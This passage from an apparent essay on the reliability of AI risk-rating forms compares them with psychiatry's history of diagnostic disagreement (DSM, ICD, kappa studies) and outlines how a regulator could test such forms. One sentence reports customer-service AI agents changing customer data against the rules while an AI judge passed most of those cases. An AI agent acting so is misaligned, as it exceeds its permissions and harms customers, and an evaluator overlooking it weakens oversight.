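Another approach is to replace the broad questions about likelihood and consequence with narrower ones whose answers a rater can check. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 observable factors in seven categories, including data risks and risks from outside suppliers. Some factors concern impact, such as how sensitive the data are, and others concern likelihood, such as how often the data change. Instead of estimating how likely an AI system is to be biased, the rater checks whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected people are and whether there have been earlier incidents.

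The rule of thumb is to start at 1 and add one level for each factor that contributes to the risk, up to 5. For the exposure of sensitive data, Murphy and Matthews give the example of a system with many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data. These three factors take the impact rating to at least 4. The final score is then:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

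Murphy and Matthews say that the method improves consistency between assessors, but they report no test of this. Nobody in the paper rates the same system twice, with or without the factors, and they call for empirical validation in their conclusion. The research they cite for splitting up judgements comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Its findings may also apply to AI risk forms, but this needs to be tested.

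The improvement is likely to be only partial. Raters can check the documentation to see whether anyone has tested the applicant-ranking tool for bias, but they have to judge for themselves whether its data are "very valuable", and a disagreement about that changes the rating by a whole level. They may also adjust the result using their own judgement.

A more serious problem is that the formula makes the score depend heavily on the rating for control effectiveness. If likelihood and impact are both 4, the score is 6.4 when control effectiveness is 3, and 3.2 when it is 4. At 5, the score is zero for any system, however dangerous. Two raters who agree on likelihood and impact could therefore get very different scores because one has more faith in the company's safeguards. A vendor could also easily be optimistic when rating control effectiveness.

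In a decision tree, a single different answer can change the category. Counting factors would make the result less sensitive to such differences. Suppose two raters answer 12 yes-or-no questions, agree on each 95% of the time and are equally likely to err in either direction. If their disagreements are independent, their totals will be within one point of each other about 94% of the time. The AIVSS formula reduced the effect of small differences in much the same way. The disadvantage is that eleven answers indicating low risk can outweigh one indicating grave danger, so such a danger may need its own rule.

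Evidence from outside AI gives some support for observable factors. In *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*, 33 ward staff used a 12-item form to rate eight short case stories. The ICC was 0.82 for violent acts but only 0.46 for violent threats. It was 0.51 for the total score and 0.42 for the overall verdict of low, moderate or high risk. Staff evidently agreed much more about whether a patient had been violent than about how dangerous the patient was. But the total was only slightly more reliable than the verdict, and with eight cases the difference could be due to chance. The average totals for the cases were also close together, between 18.4 and 25.0, which lowers the ICC.

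Turning a score into a category can also lower reliability. *Reliability and agreement during the Rapid Entire Body Assessment* tested a form for judging whether a worker's posture is likely to cause injury. Three people rated the same videos in three sessions. The expert's ICC across sessions was 0.89 for the final score and 0.73 for the risk level derived from it, and the novice's fell from 0.51 to 0.38. The confidence intervals overlap, but a drop makes sense because a one-point change near a boundary can change the risk level.

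## How psychiatry measured and reduced disagreement over diagnoses

Psychiatrists were measuring how often they disagreed long before anyone rated AI risk, and their task is similar to rating it. A clinician gathers facts about a patient, compares them with written definitions and chooses a category, which affects the treatment or benefits the patient gets. Most of the definitions come from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine.

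### Where the disagreements came from

The first studies found that psychiatrists often disagreed. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes one in which ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases, and the second opinion matched the first 57% of the time. In another, pairs of psychiatrists diagnosed 426 patients of a state hospital and chose the same specific diagnosis for only half of them.

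In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of patients. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so they had some idea of which cases were doubtful.

Ward and the same team also looked for the causes of disagreement. Two psychiatrists interviewed each patient a few minutes apart, then met to work out why they disagreed. Of 40 disagreements, they attributed 2 (5%) to the patient, for instance because the patient had told them different things. They attributed 13 (32.5%) to the psychiatrists, who had interviewed differently or given the same symptoms different weight. They attributed the other 25 (62.5%) to the classification, which had unclear criteria and sometimes forced them to choose one main category for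 a patient who fitted two.

These percentages are based on the psychiatrists' own explanations, and they may have found it easier to blame the manual than a colleague. The short break between interviews gave patients little time to change, so 5% is probably too low for interviews held weeks apart. Still, the study gave reformers a reason to start with the manual.

### Schizophrenia in New York and London

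In the 1960s, American hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, which diagnosed more depression and mania. To find out whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed, the US–UK Diagnostic Project had its own psychiatrists interview patients in New York and London in a standard way. Most of the difference in diagnoses between the two cities disappeared.

Kendell, Cooper and colleagues (1971), in *The Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, showed large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English. Although everyone saw the same interviews, the two countries' diagnoses differed greatly for some patients. In an often-quoted example, 69% of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British. Kendell and colleagues concluded that the American concept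 of schizophrenia was much broader than the British one and included part of what the British called depression, as well as many cases of mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

A study in New York alone could have missed this, because psychiatrists who share a broad concept of a disorder will often agree with each other. The same could happen with the EU AI Act, which national authorities will largely enforce. Officials in Berlin could agree closely with each other and still put a recruitment tool in a different category than officials in Madrid would.

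### Making the case with kappa

Mad in America's critical essay *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* recounts that early researchers were unsure whether 54% agreement on diagnoses was bad or tolerable. But the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer used kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, to argue that psychiatry had a serious problem. He later led the work on DSM-III, the third edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual.

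In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) recalculated the results of six studies published between 1956 and 1972. They considered reliability satisfactory for only three broad categories: intellectual disability, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. The average kappa for schizophrenia was 0.57. The studies differed in their patients and methods, so these averages are only a rough baseline for judging later manuals.

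### Explicit criteria and structured interviews

Psychiatrists adopted explicit criteria and structured interviews to reduce disagreement over diagnoses. The criteria address criterion differences by giving every clinician the same rule for turning symptoms into a diagnosis, and the interviews address information differences by having every clinician ask the same questions.

The criteria came from a group at Washington University in St. Louis. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) reports that the group began meeting in 1967 at the urging of John Feighner, then a trainee, to review earlier work on diagnosis. It soon began writing new criteria and published them for 15 conditions in 1972. Spitzer and others expanded the set to 25 conditions for research, and then to a whole manual, DSM-III, in 1980. Earlier editions of the manual had described each disorder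 briefly and in general terms. By contrast, the current rule for major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

A precise rule doesn't help if two clinicians learn about different symptoms. Aboraya and colleagues point out that in an open conversation, clinicians tend to pursue whatever is most pressing that day. A patient who mainly reports low mood at one visit and flashbacks at the next may be diagnosed with depression the first time and post-traumatic stress disorder the second. The clinicians may never find out whether the patient has both. In a structured interview, the clinician asks about each criterion in a set order and codes the answer. The best known is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). In *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R* (1994), Segal, Hersen and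 Van Hasselt reviewed studies of an early version and considered it highly reliable for most disorders.

Most studies combined the remedies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In *Assessment of reliability in multicenter collaborative research with a videotape approach* (1982), for example, interviewers from very different backgrounds reached high agreement after they were trained systematically and given structured interviews and explicit criteria to use. They also rated the same videotapes, so differences in how they would have interviewed patients could not affect their agreement.

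Repeating structured interviews is a better test of their reliability. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 535 kappas from 46 studies with 8,146 participants. The average kappa was 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for drug, alcohol and tobacco disorders. Averages for specific disorders ranged from 0.55 for psychoses such as schizophrenia to 0.81 for opioid disorders. Laura Duncan, the senior author, said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that the differences suggest structured interviews work better for "conditions with clearer behaviors or timelines". That fits the finding that ward staff agreed more about whether a young patient had been violent than about how dangerous the patient was. But results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor of how reliable any one interview, or any one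 AI risk form, will be.

### The DSM field trials

Before publishing DSM-III, Spitzer's team asked clinicians to try it on their patients. The overall kappa for the main mental disorders was 0.66 when two clinicians held separate interviews and 0.78 when both attended the same interview.

The DSM-5 trials, described in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013), used only separate interviews. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, neither of whom knew of any earlier diagnosis. In total, 279 clinicians at 11 academic centres interviewed patients in their usual way, without a structured interview, and then completed a computerised checklist of symptoms.

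Regier, Narrow and colleagues obtained usable results for 23 diagnoses in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). These are some of the results for adults.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
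| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

The figure for major depression attracted the most attention because the diagnosis is common. At the Houston site, where kappa was 0.25, clinicians diagnosed it in 36% of patients. It follows that when at least one clinician diagnosed depression, both did only about 35% of the time, compared with the 22% expected by chance.

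The criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the low figure. For generalised anxiety, Regier and colleagues also tried the old criteria and got about the same kappa. They attribute the disagreement to the mixture of problems that many patients have. If one clinician finds PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in a patient, and a second thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. This explanation is plausible, but Regier and colleagues did not test it, for example by comparing patients who had one disorder with patients who had several.

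DSM-III avoided some of this disagreement by ranking disorders, so that a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression ruled out lower-ranked ones such as generalised anxiety. Later editions dropped much of the ranking because it discarded useful information about patients. The Australian rule that the highest risk rating becomes the overall rating has a similar effect. Two officials who both rate one risk as high get the same overall rating even if they disagree about the other seven.

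Agreement also differed between sites. For bipolar I disorder, the confidence intervals at the two sites (0.08 to 0.44 and 0.57 to 0.85) do not overlap, although clinicians at both used the same criteria and checklist. A company that tests its AI risk form in one office should therefore not expect the same level of agreement in another.

It is also hard to show that explicit criteria improved everyday diagnosis. The kappa for schizophrenia, 0.46, was lower than the average of 0.57 that Spitzer and Fleiss had calculated for studies before DSM-III. But its confidence interval, 0.34 to 0.59, includes the older figure, and the patients and methods differed, so the comparison isn't evidence of either decline or progress.

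### How much agreement is acceptable

The argument over these numbers began before they were published. In January 2012, the statistician Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team wrote that a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 would be "cause for celebration", that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They compared psychiatry with other branches of medicine, where studies had found kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anaemia by looking at the inside of the eyelid and 0.07 to 0.26 for manual pelvic examinations.

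In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) objected that DSM-III had already reached a kappa of 0.66, so anything below 0.6 was a cause for concern. They also thought Kraemer had confused the reliability that other doctors achieve with the reliability they consider acceptable. One of Kraemer's comparisons was a study of children's skin infections with kappas of about 0.4, which its own researchers had called "poor".

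The DSM-5 team replied that the older trials had flattered DSM-III. Clinicians had chosen which patients to include, and the organisers had simply trusted them not to confer. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, with kappas of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65, and all four perfect kappas rested on three cases or fewer. (Regier and colleagues, also from the DSM-5 team, describe the same DSM-III sample as random, which is difficult to reconcile with clinicians choosing their patients.)

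Only five of the 23 DSM-5 diagnoses met Spitzer's standard of 0.6, while 20 met Kraemer's. Kraemer and colleagues had called the range from 0.20 to 0.39 acceptable, but when Regier and colleagues published the results a year later, they labelled it "questionable".

The DSM-5 team was right that 0.66 was a shaky benchmark, but Spitzer and colleagues had the better argument about standards, because disagreement about depression isn't harmless just because doctors often disagree about pelvic examinations too. The standard should depend on how easily someone can correct a mistake. Regier and colleagues concede that one assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses, and a patient can usually see a clinician again. If the ratings were scores that could be averaged, combining those of about four independent clinicians would raise reliability from 0.28 to 0.6. A vendor that classifies its own product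 once and then sells it for years has no built-in second assessment.

### One recording or two interviews

Research on the previous edition, DSM-IV, had often found much higher agreement, which made DSM-5 look less reliable. In 2015, Michael Chmielewski and colleagues tested whether the difference came from how the studies measured agreement. They diagnosed 339 psychiatric patients by DSM-IV criteria with the SCID. For 49 patients, a second clinician listened to a recording of the interview and made an independent diagnosis. For 218, a different clinician interviewed the patient again.

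The average kappa was 0.80 when the second clinician only heard a recording and 0.47 when the clinicians held separate interviews, with the same criteria and interview questions in both cases. If the two figures are comparable, disagreement was about three-fifths lower with recordings.

Most of the extra disagreement probably arose in the interviews, not from changes in the patients between them. The symptoms patients reported on questionnaires stayed very stable, and patients whose reports changed were no more likely to get a different diagnosis. Interviews can differ even with set questions, because clinicians decide when to probe further and a patient may describe the same month differently to two people.

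A recording removes all of that, but it can also reveal the first clinician's opinion. The SCID lets an interviewer skip the remaining questions about a disorder once the patient fails to meet a key criterion, so a listener who hears the interviewer move on can tell that the interviewer judged the criterion unmet.

Separate interviews also have disadvantages. According to *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview*, patients may remember their first answers and try to match them, or deliberately answer differently, and the cost often keeps samples small. The paper still describes separate interviews as the more valid measure, because they are closer to what happens in a clinic.

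The ICD-11 field studies took the other approach. In the main one, published by Geoffrey Reed and colleagues in 2018, 339 clinicians assessed 1,806 patients in 13 countries. Two clinicians shared the same interview and then diagnosed the patient separately, to test whether they would apply the new guidelines alike. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. These results don't show that ICD-11 is more reliable than DSM-5, because disagreement in the DSM-5 trials could also come from differences in interviewing.

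Doctors with the same information can still disagree. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Nordgaard, 2026), 1,038 doctors in 19 countries used ICD-10 to diagnose written cases, usually two each from a set of nine. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors agreed about 55% of the time. Judged against reference diagnoses the researchers had set in advance, 34% of the answers were wrong. Disagreement alone implies an error rate of at least 22%, because at least one doctor in each disagreeing pair must be wrong. The actual rate was higher, so both doctors in a pair must often have been wrong, though not necessarily with the same answer.

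| Study | What the second clinician had | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-III trial | The same interview | Kappa 0.78 |
| DSM-III trial | A separate interview | Kappa 0.66 |
| Chmielewski and colleagues | A recording | Kappa 0.80 on average |
| Chmielewski and colleagues | A separate interview | Kappa 0.47 on average |
| ICD-11 field study | The same interview | Kappa 0.45 to 0.88 |
| Regier and colleagues (DSM-5) | A separate interview | Kappa −0.03 to 0.78 |
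| Nordgaard | The same written case | Alpha 0.48 |

### What a prepared AI case file leaves out

Most tests of AI risk forms resemble the recordings. The people who scored software flaws and the participants in the Delft experiment read prepared descriptions. Their answers can show whether raters interpret the questions alike, but not whether they would have found the same facts on their own.

This hardly matters for some tasks, such as rating a chatbot reply, where every rater can read the entire reply. It matters more for an AI product in use. If a researcher writes a file on the applicant-ranking tool and mentions that recruiters seldom go past the second page, the researcher has already done the hardest part of the assessment and, by including the fact, has hinted that it is important.

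Raters who share a file therefore usually agree more than they would in real assessments. The size of the difference is unknown for AI systems, because nobody seems to have repeated Chmielewski's comparison with them, and the fall from 0.80 to 0.47 in psychiatric interviews may not carry over. A very thin file can instead make agreement lower than in a real assessment, as it may have done for the water professionals in Melbourne, because raters fill the gaps with assumptions they could otherwise have checked.

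If raters agree on a shared file but disagree after separate investigations, better definitions will do little to reduce the disagreement, and the form needs to specify what evidence to collect. Separate investigations share the practical drawbacks of repeated interviews, because the vendor's staff may prepare a more polished answer for the second assessor.

### Agreement at the cost of validity

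Critics of explicit criteria argue that a committee can make a diagnosis more reliable by listing whatever is easy to check, and end up measuring something other than the illness. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) calls psychiatric diagnoses "open concepts", which have fuzzy boundaries, an unclear inner nature and an endlessly extendable list of possible signs. The DSM-5 criteria for schizophrenia are signs of the illness, not the illness itself. Regier and colleagues accept that this can be a problem. They give the example of fever, which doctors can measure very reliably even though patients with a fever don't all have the same disease.

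The rule for depression has a similar weakness. Patients can satisfy it with any of 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients can both qualify with only one symptom in common. Two clinicians might agree that both patients have major depression without knowing whether the same treatment would help them.

Defenders reply, in Spitzer and Fleiss's words, that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid." Under the standard theory of measurement, if raters' errors are independent, a rating can't correlate with the true condition more strongly than the square root of its reliability. The correlation can therefore be at most about 0.53 when reliability is 0.28, and 0.80 when reliability is 0.64.

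This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because 0.80 is only an upper limit. A vague form with a reliability of 0.49 could have a correlation of 0.6 with real risk, while a precise form with a reliability of 0.81 could have a correlation of only 0.3 because its questions cover the wrong things. The 80% rule for the applicant-ranking tool could have the same problem as the precise form if the tool's main fault were misreading CVs.

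Results from psychiatry suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. The ICD-11 guidelines mostly avoid strict symptom counts, and clinicians who assessed a patient in the same interview still agreed fairly well. Some broad diagnoses also had good agreement in the DSM-5 trials. Autism spectrum disorder, which combines several older diagnoses, had a kappa of 0.69. However, merging categories removes distinctions that clinicians used to disagree about. An AI risk form that merged "medium" and "high" would gain agreement in the same way, but it would be worse if the two levels needed different safeguards.

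### Where the comparison with AI risk fails

A diagnosis mostly concerns a condition the patient has now or had recently. Some questions on AI risk forms are similar. For example, a second assessor can check whether the ranking tool scores applicants. But the rater may also have to estimate how likely the tool is to shut out qualified women next year. Two raters with the same facts and definitions can answer 10% and 30%, and no interview, however well structured, will settle which is right. Psychiatry's two remedies weren't designed for this kind of disagreement. Forms used to predict violence or reoffending are a closer comparison for such questions than diagnosis is.

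It is also harder to check a risk rating later than a diagnosis. Regier and colleagues list several ways to check a diagnosis, including the course of the illness, the response to treatment and whether the disorder runs in families. A year without trouble from the ranking tool is compatible with estimates of both 10% and 30%. The estimates could be compared with outcomes across a hundred similar tools, but not for a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred. A high rating can also lead the company to add safeguards that prevent the harm that would have confirmed it.

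Psychiatrists, like AI vendors, can have a stake in the classification they choose. Aboraya and colleagues describe pressure on clinicians to choose diagnoses that insurers reimburse at a higher rate. Unlike psychiatrists, who diagnose other people, vendors usually classify their own products under the AI Act.

People who rate AI models have one advantage over psychiatrists. A company can give two assessors identical copies of a model to test independently, whereas two psychiatrists can't separately interview the same patient at the same moment. Identical copies would nearly eliminate the first of Ward's three causes for questions about the model itself, but not for questions about how people use it. Recruiters, for example, may read further down the list on the day an assessor is watching.

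## How to test a rating form and what to change

Organisations seldom check whether raters agree before they rely on a form. Forms that predict reoffending can influence whether someone stays in prison, yet a review of studies of these forms, cited by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, found that fewer than 4% examined agreement between raters. A useful test of an AI risk form shows why raters disagree as well as how often, because a badly worded question and a missing fact need different fixes.

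### Interviews before the main test

The cheapest way to test a rating form is a cognitive interview, in which a researcher watches someone fill in the form and asks them to think aloud and restate each question in their own words. If a rater explains "narrow procedural task" as "a task with few steps", the researcher has found a misreading before calculating kappa.

Ten interviews will reveal most common problems but miss many rarer ones. The chance that at least one of ten raters misreads a question is 89% if one rater in five misreads it, and 40% if one in twenty does. The designer should revise the form after the first ten interviews and then interview different people, since the first group already knows what the questions mean.

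Raters' explanations of why they chose an answer are less trustworthy than their paraphrases of a question. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so they infer each rater's rules from the ratings. Software identifies features of each text, such as a mention of weapons, then searches for simple rules that predict when the rater will call a text unsafe. Such rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels from five AI models. The method needs many ratings from each person (350 in their study of human raters), so it is better suited to a company that rates chatbot replies all day than to a vendor with one product.

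### Choosing the cases and the raters

Most AI systems are easy to classify, so a random sample would waste much of the raters' time. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 chatbot requests were. They selected the requests from 62,612 that a language model had written to span the range from harmless to clearly harmful. They aimed to take 84% from the middle of that range and only 2% from its two ends. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm.

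Another way to find borderline cases is to look for ones people have already disagreed about. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, prioritizing those on which earlier raters had split most evenly. A regulator could do the same by having five or six experts classify a long list of AI systems and keeping the ones they disagree about.

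Agreement on such a set will be lower than in everyday work. Rastogi and colleagues' 637 raters reached an inter-rater reliability of only 0.24, probably partly because of the images chosen. The set should also include some cases whose category an authority has already settled, such as the European Commission's CV database, because high agreement alone doesn't show that a form works. In an extreme example from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), an AI judge assessed whether customer-service agents had handled requests correctly. It repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's answer key in only 56.2% of cases. It also passed at least 10 of the 11 cases in which an agent had changed a customer's data against the rules.

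The raters should come from the groups that will use the form, such as vendors' lawyers, engineers and government officials, but none of them should have helped write it. Money may be better spent on more raters per case than on more cases. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that extra ratings per item are an efficient way to reach statistically significant results when comparing AI systems. It also finds that results look more certain than they are if the analysis ignores differences between raters.

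Suppose a regulator prepares files on 80 AI systems, 60 of them near the boundary between high-risk and not high-risk. It recruits 80 raters, half from vendors and half from public authorities. Each rater independently rates 12 systems, so each system gets 12 ratings.

### Two versions, two occasions and separate investigations

The regulator randomly assigns half the raters to the old form and half to the new one, so each system gets six ratings on each form. It should randomise separately within each profession, to avoid the imbalance that made the lawyers' results in the Delft experiment hard to interpret. If the new form changes the wording, the scale and the scoring rule at once, the test can show whether the new form works but not which change mattered.

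Some weeks later, the raters classify a few of the same systems again, mixed with new ones. Half use the same version of the form as before and half use the other. If raters change 10% of their ratings when the form stays the same and 25% when it changes, the form probably accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. The file on each system must not change between the two ratings. The interval can be long, because a file can be kept the same and a patient can't. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people had two diagnostic interviews about nine days apart, while the people who scored software flaws for Wunder and colleagues did so again after nine months.

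Shared files hide disagreement about facts, so the test also needs an arm in which raters gather the facts themselves. For perhaps eight of the systems, two assessors should separately read the documents, question the vendor and watch people use the product, without knowing what the other found. The regulator can then compare the agreement between these assessors with the agreement between raters who read a shared file on the same eight systems. Eight is too few for a precise estimate, but the assessors' notes will show which facts one of them missed.

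### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The regulator should choose its statistic and its target before it sees any ratings, as Im did with the agreement statistic. Otherwise it could choose whichever figure looks best. The two neurologists' diagnoses, for example, gave five different kappas.

A reasonable target for the plan above is that when at least one of two raters places a system in the high-risk category, both do so at least 80% of the time, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval no lower than 70%. With one pair of raters per system, that takes about 60 such systems, so the regulator's 60 borderline cases are roughly enough. The extra ratings of each system help a little.

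It also needs a target for validity. On the cases with settled categories, raters using the new form should miss no more high-risk systems than raters using the old one. Without this condition, a form that led raters to mark every system "low" would pass on agreement. The 80% figure is a judgement about how many vendors can acceptably get a different answer from a different rater, so setting it takes more thought than copying a cut-off from Landis and Koch.

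### How much averaging helps

When raters disagree, a common response is to average several people's ratings of each system. Whether this works depends on where the disagreement comes from. Statisticians split the variation in the ratings into parts called variance components. Suppose a test of a form with a numerical score gives these results.

| Source of variation | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
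| Cases | 0.50 | Some systems really are riskier than others |
| Raters | 0.15 | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Form version | 0.10 | One version leads to higher ratings than another |
| Residual | 0.25 | Everything else, such as a rater's mood or an unusual view of one system |

The variances add up to 1.00. As with the ICC, reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from the cases, so for one rater it is 0.50.

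Averaging four raters' scores divides the rater and residual variances by four, because one person's strictness partly cancels another's leniency. Their sum falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The form variance stays at 0.10, because all four raters used the same version, which shifted their answers in the same direction. Reliability is then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10), or about 0.71.

Even with a million raters, the form variance of 0.10 would remain, and reliability could not exceed 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. Splitting the raters evenly between two versions of the form halves that variance and raises the limit.

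| Raters averaged | All on one version | Half on each of two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | (not possible) |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The form variance matters when scores must be comparable across versions, for example when two government departments word the question differently. Within one department, the wording would raise or lower every score equally and leave the order of the systems unchanged. A test that used only one version would not detect the form variance and would put the reliability of one rater at 0.56. Estimating this variance well takes more than two versions, because two averages are weak evidence of how much a third would differ. The calculation also assumes that a version shifts the scores of all systems equally. If a new wording raised the scores of recruitment tools and lowered those of chatbots,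 that difference would be part of the residual, but extra raters would not remove it.

When every rater uses the same form and only differences between raters matter, the Spearman–Brown formula is enough. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, r was 0.269 for all items together. The formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, the value Jafari and colleagues report for the average of the three. *PainterBench* (2026) applies the formula to creativity ratings of drawings, where reliability was 0.39 for one rater and 0.84 for the average of eight.

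The formula can also give the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. Reaching 0.75 takes at least 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, which is five for the drawings and nine for the chatbot replies. Few companies will pay nine psychiatrists to read every reply, so improving the form may be cheaper.

A second rater usually improves reliability more than any later one. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments* (2025) reports this for people who score essays. In the invented example, the second rater raises reliability by 0.13, while going from four raters to eight raises it by 0.06. An organisation that now uses one rater should therefore try two before it considers a panel.

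Training raters won't help much if reliability is low only because the cases are very similar. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that a safety item had a reliability of 0.60, mainly because nearly all the AI models scored close to the top.

Averages don't suit every form either. A product can't be halfway between exempt and high-risk, so legal categories need a vote or a ruling.

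### Matching the repair to the finding

Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement in a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were meant to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should help with this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the rules didn't specify whether that was good enough, so a clearer rule is needed. Oesterling and colleagues attribute a third kind of disagreement to differing values, and neither change would remove it.

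For an AI risk form, the results of the test point to repairs in much the same way.

| What the test shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Raters paraphrase a question differently | Unclear wording | Split or reword the question and print the definition beside it |
| Raters agree on a shared file but not after separate investigations | Different facts | List the evidence to collect, or use a structured interview |
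| One group is steadily stricter than another | Different standards, or a stake in the result | Train raters with feedback, add vignettes or choose another assessor |
| Raters change their own answers after some weeks | Scale points without a clear meaning | Describe the points, or give likelihoods as numbers |
| Small differences in answers lead to distant categories | The scoring rule | Change the rule, for example by counting observable factors |
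| Two versions give different average ratings | Wording, labels or options | Use one version everywhere, chosen by its results on settled cases |
| Raters share the facts and the rule and still disagree | Forecasts or values | Report the spread and let an authority decide |

The likely causes are a starting point and may be wrong. For example, a rater who changes an answer may have been careless, and a group that rates more strictly than others may be right.

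### Described scale points

A described scale point gives raters an observable example instead of only a number or word. On a scale for how much the applicant-ranking tool influences recruiters, a 2 could be described as "recruiters opened most applications beyond the second page in the last ten vacancies", and a 4 as "recruiters opened almost none of them".

The evidence for such descriptions is mixed. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two trained raters scored 30 pieces of feedback given to surgeons, using scales with described points. Their weighted kappas were 0.72 for urgency, 0.76 for whether the surgeon could act on the feedback and 0.79 for encouragement (95% interval 0.46 to 0.91). Nobody rated the feedback without the descriptions, so we can't tell from this study whether they helped. The psychiatrists agreed poorly even though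 they had detailed descriptions of every point.

Research on job appraisals is also discouraging. In 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed decades of studies of rating formats and found so little difference between formats that they called for a moratorium on format research.

Revising the descriptions after a trial looks more promising. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) compared one set of human scores for educational chatbots with an AI rater's scores, then rewrote the scoring guide where agreement was low. Exact agreement rose from 76.7% to 82.8%, and weighted kappa from 0.81 to 0.88. But the AI rater follows written instructions unusually literally, and the study had no comparison group.

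Descriptions probably help when they settle a point that raters dispute, such as whether a chatbot must say in its reply that it is an AI. The cognitive interviews can identify these points.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short invented case that every rater rates along with the real cases. (The term is unrelated to the anchoring effect of numbers.) Because everyone reads the same vignette, differences in their ratings of it show how strict they are.

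Gary King and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2004 with a survey question about how much say people had in their government. Respondents in China reported having more say than respondents in Mexico, although only the Mexicans could vote a national government out of office. Both groups also rated invented people with various degrees of influence. The Chinese respondents rated the same invented person higher, so they were evidently using the labels more generously. After King and colleagues corrected for this, Mexico ranked above China.

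On a recruitment form, three vignettes could describe a tool that lists applicants by date, one that also flags missing licences, and one that scores every applicant. Suppose the vendor's lawyer rates the three tools' influence on hiring as 1, 2 and 3, and the personnel manager rates it as 2, 4 and 5. If the lawyer gives the real tool a 3 and the manager gives it a 5, both have rated it the same as the tool that scores every applicant, so they agree about the tool and differ only in how they use the scale.

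The correction assumes that each rater applies the same standard to the vignettes as to the real case. A vendor may well judge an invented competitor's product more strictly than its own. Vignettes also can't show which rater's standard is legally correct, so at least one should be an official example with a known category.

Examples at the two ends of a scale are less useful because few raters need help with such clear cases. Li and colleagues gave raters a question about the weather as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100. Raters disagreed most in the middle and upper range, where they had no examples, though the study didn't test whether more examples would have reduced the disagreement.

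### Training raters

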